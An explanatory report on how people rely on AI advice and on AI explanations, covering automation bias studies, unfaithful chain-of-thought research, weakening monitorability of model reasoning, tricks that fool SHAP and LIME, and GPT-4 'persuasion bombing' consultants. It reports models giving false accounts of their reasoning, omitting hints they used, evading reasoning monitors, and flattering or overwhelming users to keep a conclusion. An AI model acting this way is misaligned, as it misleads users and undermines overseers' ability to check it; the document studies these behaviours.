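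Whether advice helps depends heavily on how often it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was incorrect. With those effects, the AI would need to be right only about 26% of the time to raise average accuracy. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from incorrect advice, which raises the threshold to about 42%. Both thresholds assume that a missed fracture and a false alarm are equally bad, an assumption no hospital would make.

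When people see the AI's answer before forming their own view, researchers cannot count how many changed their minds. They need a comparison group, because some people who agree with a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for example, students without software also missed many dangerous medicines, so the faulty alerts did not cause every omission by the students who had them.

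### Radiologists and mammograms

One of the best-known experiments on automation bias from before language models became common in such research tested radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

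| Radiologists | Rated correctly when suggestion was right | When suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced ones then misrated more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

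These figures do not show how much the advice reduced accuracy, because they compare two sets of mammograms rather than the same mammograms read with and without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a deployed tool.

A later British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI product and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. Of the 14 cancers the software had missed, the median reader found 71% without it and 39% with it.

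Readers correctly cleared more of the false-alarm cases with AI than without it, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues' findings would suggest. In these 14 cases, the software had marked something suspicious although the woman did not have cancer. Readers cleared 21% of them without AI and 39% with it. One possible reason is that the software scored each mark out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. In a normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks scored only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked that image without AI, but only two did with it. The main danger in this study was therefore the omission error.

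Studies since 2023 have consistently found that experience helps doctors resist wrong advice, but they differ on how much. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's BI-RADS suggestions by one category. The least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of altered cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, though each group had only two readers. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice gave little protection. Across all six readers, the altered advice prevailed in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding and in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

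Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers assessed brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. An organization may be right to rely on senior staff to catch some kinds of error, but it would need to test those staff on its own cases.

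All of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a working clinic would see. The best evidence from ordinary screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI scored each woman's risk to decide whether one or two radiologists would read her images, and marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that screening missed. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was no worse. Radiologists may still have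 overlooked cancers because the software did not mark them, but if so, the system's benefits made up for those misses.

### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. It leads to underreliance, though people can also reject good advice for other reasons, such as not having read it carefully.

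The dermatologists kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had started out wrong and CORA was right. That is more than three times the 17 correct answers they gave up when CORA was wrong. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so doctors who copied it every time would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved by using their judgement. Perfect judgement about when to follow CORA would have achieved 94%, the share of decisions in which the doctor, CORA or both were right.

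In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it, so the physicians who had it gained little of the model's advantage.

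According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the comparison with the model alone was exploratory, and the trial did not show that overconfidence caused the result. The physicians may have asked the model poor questions. In a different trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. A more recent trial, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested giving the AI's opinion either first or second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI still had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

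### Are people and AI better together?

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in fields from medicine to spotting fake reviews. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 is a difference of half a standard deviation.

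People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy mattered, letting the better of the two work alone would have been the better choice on average.

The average conceals a split that matters more. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain over both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss relative to the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this, since the AI was equally accurate in both:

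| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did better with advice in both tasks. But with hotel reviews, where they were barely better than chance on their own, people who could override the AI scored four points lower than the AI alone. With birds, they evidently knew when to ignore it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the algorithm, but the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

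Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern also appears with generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18), although only 171 results allowed that comparison.

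AI agents found and selected the papers for the update and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from another family check more. Even if they found no errors in 30 papers, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, by the formula from Lijo given earlier. The update's close match with the 2024 result, which people produced by hand, is a better reason to trust it than these checks.

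*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the pessimistic reading. It reanalysed the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them whether their answers had been right. There was tentative evidence of better results in the experiments that gave such feedback. People can hardly learn when to trust an adviser without finding out when it was wrong. But feedback may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted invented patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw results that contradicted the system, but struggled to learn from them.

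There is also evidence that people can add something to a strong model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had unaided, even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself, and that improvement can't have come merely from copying its answers. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, though, and as AI outperforms people on more tasks, their overrides will more often be mistakes.

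### When it is reasonable to defer

People can reasonably follow an AI against their own judgement when they know it is more reliable than they are on that kind of case. In 219 decisions in the dermatology study, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 171 of them. A doctor who always deferred to CORA would have been right in 78% of these cases, and one who never deferred in 22%. The doctors in the study decided case by case and ended up right in 64%. They had no way of knowing that deferring would make them more accurate, because nobody told them whether CORA's earlier answers had been correct.

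Whether doctors should defer to an AI depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as how often the AI is right. CORA was right in 171 disagreements and wrong in 48, so always deferring to it is the better policy only if accepting wrong advice is less than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. If the AI calls a mole harmless but the doctor suspects melanoma, the doctor should order a biopsy even if the AI is usually right, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The same reasoning favours following the AI when it flags a possible melanoma in a mole the doctor considers harmless.

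"This kind of case" is the hardest part of the condition to satisfy. The British readers, working without the software, found most of the cancers it had missed. A hospital that told them to defer because the software was more accurate overall would miss those cancers, because even a less accurate reader is useful if their mistakes are different. The physicians in Pakistan had a related problem. ChatGPT's unaltered advice was good, so someone who had worked with it for months would have had grounds to trust it, but that experience would not have prepared them for the three cases with altered advice.

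A hospital can compare its doctors' accuracy with the AI's by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of patients, and checking both against the confirmed diagnosis. It may find that the AI does better on common rashes and the doctors on rare ones. Asking doctors to reconsider the AI's diagnosis of every common rash would then probably add errors, and their time would do more good on the rare ones.

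## When a model explains its own answer

A doctor who disagrees with a language model's diagnosis can ask the model to explain it, and the model will give reasons whether or not they played any part in the diagnosis. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) takes a simple sum and compares a model's explanation of its answer with what happened inside the model.

### Adding 36 and 59

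Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by tracing how some "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, activated others. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers around 36 and around 60 activated a feature for a sum around 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

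When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the trace showed that Claude had used the two parallel paths instead. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training, because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had no such examples to imitate when it learned to add without writing out the steps.

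The explanation was a harmless post hoc rationalization. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, so a reader could use the explanation to check the answer. It would be less useful for predicting the model's mistakes, because a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a model whose rough estimate came out too high might answer 105.

One sum in one small model can't show how often explanations are unfaithful. The trace is also an approximation, because it comes from a "replacement model" in which more interpretable components imitate some of the original ones, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic says that even on short prompts, this tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation. The researchers did check that the "6 plus 9" feature affects answers. The same feature was active when Claude predicted the publication year 1995 in a reference.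 When the researchers swapped it for a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

Claude also gave its explanation after the answer, too late for it to affect the sum. Models can instead write out their steps first, called a chain of thought, and use them to reach the answer. Anthropic found that these steps are sometimes genuine. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, finding the square root of 64.

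On a harder problem, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none and the researchers found no evidence of any calculation. In another version, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt said that someone had already worked out the result as 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.

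### Testing explanations with hints

Few people can trace a model's internal activity, but researchers can test whether its explanations are faithful using only questions and answers. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

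Suppose a model changes its answer to the hinted option on 300 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 75 of those cases. Its faithfulness score is then 25%. Some answers would have changed without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If that accounts for 20 of the 300 changes, the hint caused only 280, and the score rises to about 27%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this approach to test GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the researchers arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question and gave other reasons for it. Biased prompts cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and one mentioned the bias.

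Those models are long obsolete, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two of these models six kinds of hint about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as information from unauthorized access to a computer system, which an employer would want to know about. Claude mentioned this hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

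A hint test can detect only the influences that somebody thought to insert. Even so, the housing office from the earlier example could use a version of it by removing an applicant's nationality from the file and rerunning the ranking several times. If the applicant's position consistently changes, and the model's reasons never mentioned nationality, those reasons were incomplete.

### Contradictions without a hint

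Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions, with nothing inserted to mislead the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they used pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. At most one answer can be "yes". Some models consistently said "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a coherent argument each time, in some cases by changing the facts they cited. The researchers call this "implicit post-hoc rationalization", because the model seems to lean towards one answer before it produces the argument.

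| Model | Pairs with such contradictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure amounts to two of 4,834 pairs. It is compatible with the hint test, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted the hint 75% of the time, because the denominators are different. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which the model had learned which river was longer. An office that uses a good model for easy factual questions will probably see few rationalizations. But when something improper does influence an answer, the stated reasons may well omit it.

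### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A hint that names the answer requires no working out, so a model can use it without mentioning it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer the model would have given anyway from one that computes the answer. In their experiments on tasks too hard to do without written steps, models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed human-written strategies.

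*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the best case for reading a model's reasoning even though that reasoning is sometimes unfaithful. It argues that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour but still deserves investment alongside other safeguards. It also warns that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Measurements from late 2026 support this warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra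 solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Anthropic has seen the same change in its own models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

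These results weaken the argument from necessity, since a problem that once required written reasoning may no longer require it. If the same is true outside mathematics, a model could rank ten job applicants without first writing out any reasoning, and the paragraph under each name would have no role in the ranking. None of these results shows how often current models misstate their reasons in everyday work.

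### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many organizations use predictive models that produce only a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A separate program then explains the number. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) complain in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that medical decision support tools give doctors a finished conclusion, and that the support consists mostly of justifying it with such explanations.

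One popular method relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted it for predictions under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the group's members and the prediction as the winnings. If the inputs are revealed to the model one at a time, each may change the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

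As a formula, with *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other inputs, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in *S*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Suppose a bank's model predicts the following risks of default for one applicant:

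| What the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| Income only | 18% |
| Missed payments only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

If income comes first, it adds 8 points and missed payments add the other 22. If missed payments come first, they add 6 points and income adds 24. The Shapley value of income is therefore (8 + 24)/2 = 16 points, and the Shapley value of missed payments is (6 + 22)/2 = 14 points. These add up to the 30-point difference between the average applicant's 10% and this applicant's 40%.

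Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and an input that never changes the result must get nothing. But the 16 points don't mean the applicant's risk would fall by 16 points with a higher income. Most of the risk in this example comes from the combination of inputs, and the two averages don't show that. The Shapley values also describe the model's prediction, which may be wrong.

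### Two explanations of one prediction

A real model usually needs all its inputs, so a program that estimates what the model would predict from income alone has to fill in the other inputs. It can do this in more than one defensible way, and the choice can change the explanation.

Suppose another bank's model uses only income. It predicts a 30% risk for applicants with low incomes and 10% for those with high incomes. Half of the applicants are in each group, so the average prediction is 20%. The bank also records postcodes, which the model doesn't use. Everyone in the town's northern postcode has a low income, and everyone in its southern postcode has a high income. A northern applicant therefore gets a prediction of 30%, which is 10 percentage points above the average.

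One version of the method fills in a missing input with values from all applicants. Revealing the postcode never changes the prediction, so income gets all 10 points and the postcode gets none. Another version fills in only values that are realistic given the inputs already revealed. After the northern postcode is revealed, it fills in a low income, so the prediction rises to 30% before the actual income is revealed. Whichever input comes first gets 10 points and the other gets none, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

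Both calculations are correct. The first shows which inputs the model's formula uses, and the second shows which facts about the applicant carry information about the prediction. Someone investigating discrimination by neighbourhood might want both, but a customer whose letter reports only one won't know that the other exists.

Explanation methods built on different principles can diverge even more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often identify different inputs as most important to a prediction, and that practitioners tend to resolve the conflict with improvised rules of thumb. Confirmation bias may lead a manager who already trusts a model to keep the explanation that looks most reasonable.

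### Explanations that hide a bias

A dishonest developer can go further and build a model whose explanations look innocent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP both alter a person's details many times and record how the model's predictions change. Many of the altered records look unlike any real person. One might describe a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

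The researchers built a model that recognized such artificial records and used a harmless input to make decisions about them, but discriminated by race when assessing real people. The explanation methods drew mostly on the artificial records, so they could wrongly identify the harmless input as the basis for the model's decisions about real people.

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair, without changing the model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but treat groups more equally. A company could keep using the unfair model and publish the rules as a description of how the model decides.

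Substitute rules offered as an explanation of a model can match most of its decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The substitute rules refuse 10 of the approved men, approve 10 of the refused women, and otherwise agree with the model. They match 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90%, which sounds like a good explanation. Yet they give loans to 50 men and 50 women, so the model's 20-point gap disappears. A company can use the same trick to answer a single complaint, because it only needs fair-looking rules that happen to give the same result for that customer.

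In both cases, examining the explanation more closely is unlikely to help. An auditor with the real decisions could count approvals by group and find the 20-point gap in minutes. They could also apply the published rules to past applicants and ask the lender about the 20 people for whom the rules give the wrong result.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) would avoid the problem by using a readable model instead of an opaque one where it will do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it.

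Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three simple rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. People may well object that the first rule treats men and women differently, but they can see the rule and argue about it.

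Rudin's position is persuasive for tables of figures like these, and an organization that buys an opaque model should at least find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple one. Her proposal doesn't extend easily to drafting reports or answering questions in plain language, because no short list of rules can do those jobs.

A readable model can also be a bad one. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are identical at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both patients the same prediction. Its explanation could be perfectly faithful and still omit the most important fact, whether the patient is recovering or getting worse, because that information was never in its input.

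### Reading the activity inside a model

For language models, the remaining hope is to check their stated reasons against their internal activity, as Anthropic did with the sum. In that study, understanding the activity for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Newer tools translate the activity into text automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first copy takes a list of numbers recording the original model's internal state and describes that state in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. A better reconstruction means that the description kept more of the original information.

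Anthropic used the tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful. A model's written reasons aren't tested against its internal state in this way, but both they and the tool's descriptions are plausible text that a language model produces about something readers can't see.

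In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI. Several common methods for explaining neural networks produce reasonable-looking explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Anyone who relies on such a method should therefore also run it on an untrained network. If the results look equally convincing, they are not evidence about the trained network.

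Researchers disagree about how much of a model they will eventually understand. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are already understandable, contrary to the common view that they mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples.

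Two leading research groups have lowered their immediate ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had shifted from reconstructing how whole networks function to working on specific safety problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. Tools that read internal activity now help monitor Anthropic's models in use, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Most customers can't use such tools on commercial models, because the companies that sell access to those models generally provide only the text, not the internal activity.

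## Reviewers who are shown explanations or question the model

Most organizations have to judge an AI's output from what appears on the screen. A reviewer can read the model's explanation of its answer or question the model in a chat. Either can make the reviewer more willing to accept a wrong answer, even though both feel like checking. This can happen whether or not the explanation is faithful.

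### Twelve cars and an unreliable adviser

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people recruited through Prolific judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They could change each answer after seeing an AI's. For 102 people, the AI's answers came with explanations made with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The other 98 saw only the answers. Nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right.

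The AI was 98% accurate on test data, which left too few mistakes to study. The researchers therefore altered some of its input data to cause errors and set its accuracy at 50%, the same as random guessing between the two possible answers.

On average, participants made 1.0 harmful change and 0.6 helpful ones over the twelve cars, so the advice lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points. That doesn't prove they were gullible. If they were right about 62% of the cars at first, the AI's six wrong answers would have contradicted about 3.7 correct judgements, and its six right answers about 2.3 incorrect ones. Someone who followed the AI at random would then make about 1.6 harmful changes for every helpful one, which is close to the observed ratio.

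### Feeling that one understands the AI

Matschak and colleagues focused mainly on "perceived transparency", meaning how well people feel they understand an AI's reasoning. They propose that this feeling can lead to harmful changes of mind. People who think they can follow the reasoning may conclude that the AI is competent. They may also hold the AI responsible for the result, and so put less effort into checking the result themselves. But people who understand the reasoning may be better at spotting a mistake.

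After the twelve cars, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility on seven-point scales. The researchers then estimated how perceived transparency was related to changes of mind, both directly and through the other two ratings:

| Relationship with perceived transparency | Helpful changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.029 | −0.255 |
| Through trust and responsibility | 0.145 | 0.428 |
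| Total | 0.174 | 0.173 |

These figures are in standard deviations. The two figures above the total are statistically significant for harmful changes but too uncertain to distinguish from zero for helpful ones. According to the paper's abstract, effects comparable to those on harmful changes "do not emerge" for helpful ones. That is true of the separate routes, but the totals are practically identical. People whose perceived transparency was one standard deviation higher followed the AI more often, making about 0.24 more harmful changes and 0.17 more helpful ones over the twelve cars.

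The evidence that explanations caused harm is weaker still, because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who felt they understood the AI. Explanations raised perceived transparency slightly. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw explanations made, on average, about 0.3 more harmful changes and 0.08 more helpful ones than people who didn't. With about 100 people in each group, both differences could well be due to chance.

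Another problem is that participants rated the AI after they had finished. One statement they rated was that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation", and anyone who had often switched to the AI's answer could truthfully agree. Following the AI may therefore have caused the high responsibility ratings, rather than the reverse. The two psychological mechanisms are plausible, but establishing them would require an experiment that varies trust or responsibility directly, for example by telling half of the participants that they must defend their answers.

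### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it unchecked. In their view, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone answering a question about a passage saves little effort by reading the AI's written argument instead of the passage.

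In one experiment, participants had to decide which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

In small mazes, highlighting the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, because they could easily solve the maze without it. In medium-sized mazes, any benefit was too small to detect. In the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a coloured line hits a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

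A second study gave another group the same route as a written list, such as "left, up, right, up", which readers had to trace through the maze step by step. The list was no better than giving no explanation. Since it contained the same information as the highlighted line, the difference must have come from the effort of using it.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can change the line's colour has already detected the mistake and could withhold the answer, which makes the result less impressive. Similarly, in an office, if an AI's report quotes a contract, a simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the contract before anyone spends time on the report.

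A further 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of either one cent or fifty cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. A manager who wants careful review can therefore make checks easier or more worthwhile.

This account fits the car experiment well. A SHAP chart might show that low mileage raised the estimate, but that looks equally sensible whether the estimate is right or wrong. The chart had no visible sign of error comparable to a line crossing a wall, so participants would have needed something like recent sales of similar cars to check the price.

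Explanations can help even when they don't let the reader verify the answer. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, people were better at judging a model's answers when the wording showed how sure the model was, although a phrase like "I am not sure" gives a reader no way to check the answer. An explanation can also reveal an unacceptable reason. If a hiring tool's explanation lists an applicant's nationality as a reason for marking her down, the employer should reject the result without first working out whether she would have been good at the job.

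An explanation is most useful when it looks different for wrong answers than for right ones and the reader can easily see the difference. The route written out in words shows that it is also not enough for a reader to be able to verify the answer in principle. Mazes are well suited to such explanations because the experimenters made every wrong route cross a visible wall. A language model, by contrast, can give a wrong answer with an explanation in which every step looks fine.

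### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Reviewers who are not satisfied with an explanation can ask for a better one. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output while they analysed an invented company's clothing brands and chose one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are the consultants who challenged the model, fewer than a third did so.

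The researchers call the pattern in these replies "persuasion bombing". When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics and other supporting information. When they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals.

The researchers sorted these tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. Appeals to credibility included showing calculations and apologizing for errors while presenting them as minor. Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing "we", as if the model and the consultant were partners.

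A large amount of new material makes checking harder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Suppose a consultant doubts one figure, and the model's reply adds ten more in support, each of which takes three minutes to verify. Checking now takes half an hour instead of three minutes, so a consultant with only ten minutes to spare will have to take most of the new figures on trust.

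There is good evidence that a large volume of information persuades people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, apparently because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length.

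Persuasiveness is weak evidence of truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant had named and was unsure about. Arguing for the truth gave the model no consistent advantage. In both of these experiments, however, the model had been told which side to take, whereas the consultants gave GPT-4 no such instruction.

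The consultant study can't show that challenging GPT-4 made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, because the consultants chose when to challenge it. Perhaps they did so most in long or difficult conversations, where replies would have grown longer anyway. Walsh also doesn't report how many changed their minds. Researchers could test the effect by telling a random half of the consultants to question the model and recording everyone's recommendation before and after, much as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatologists.

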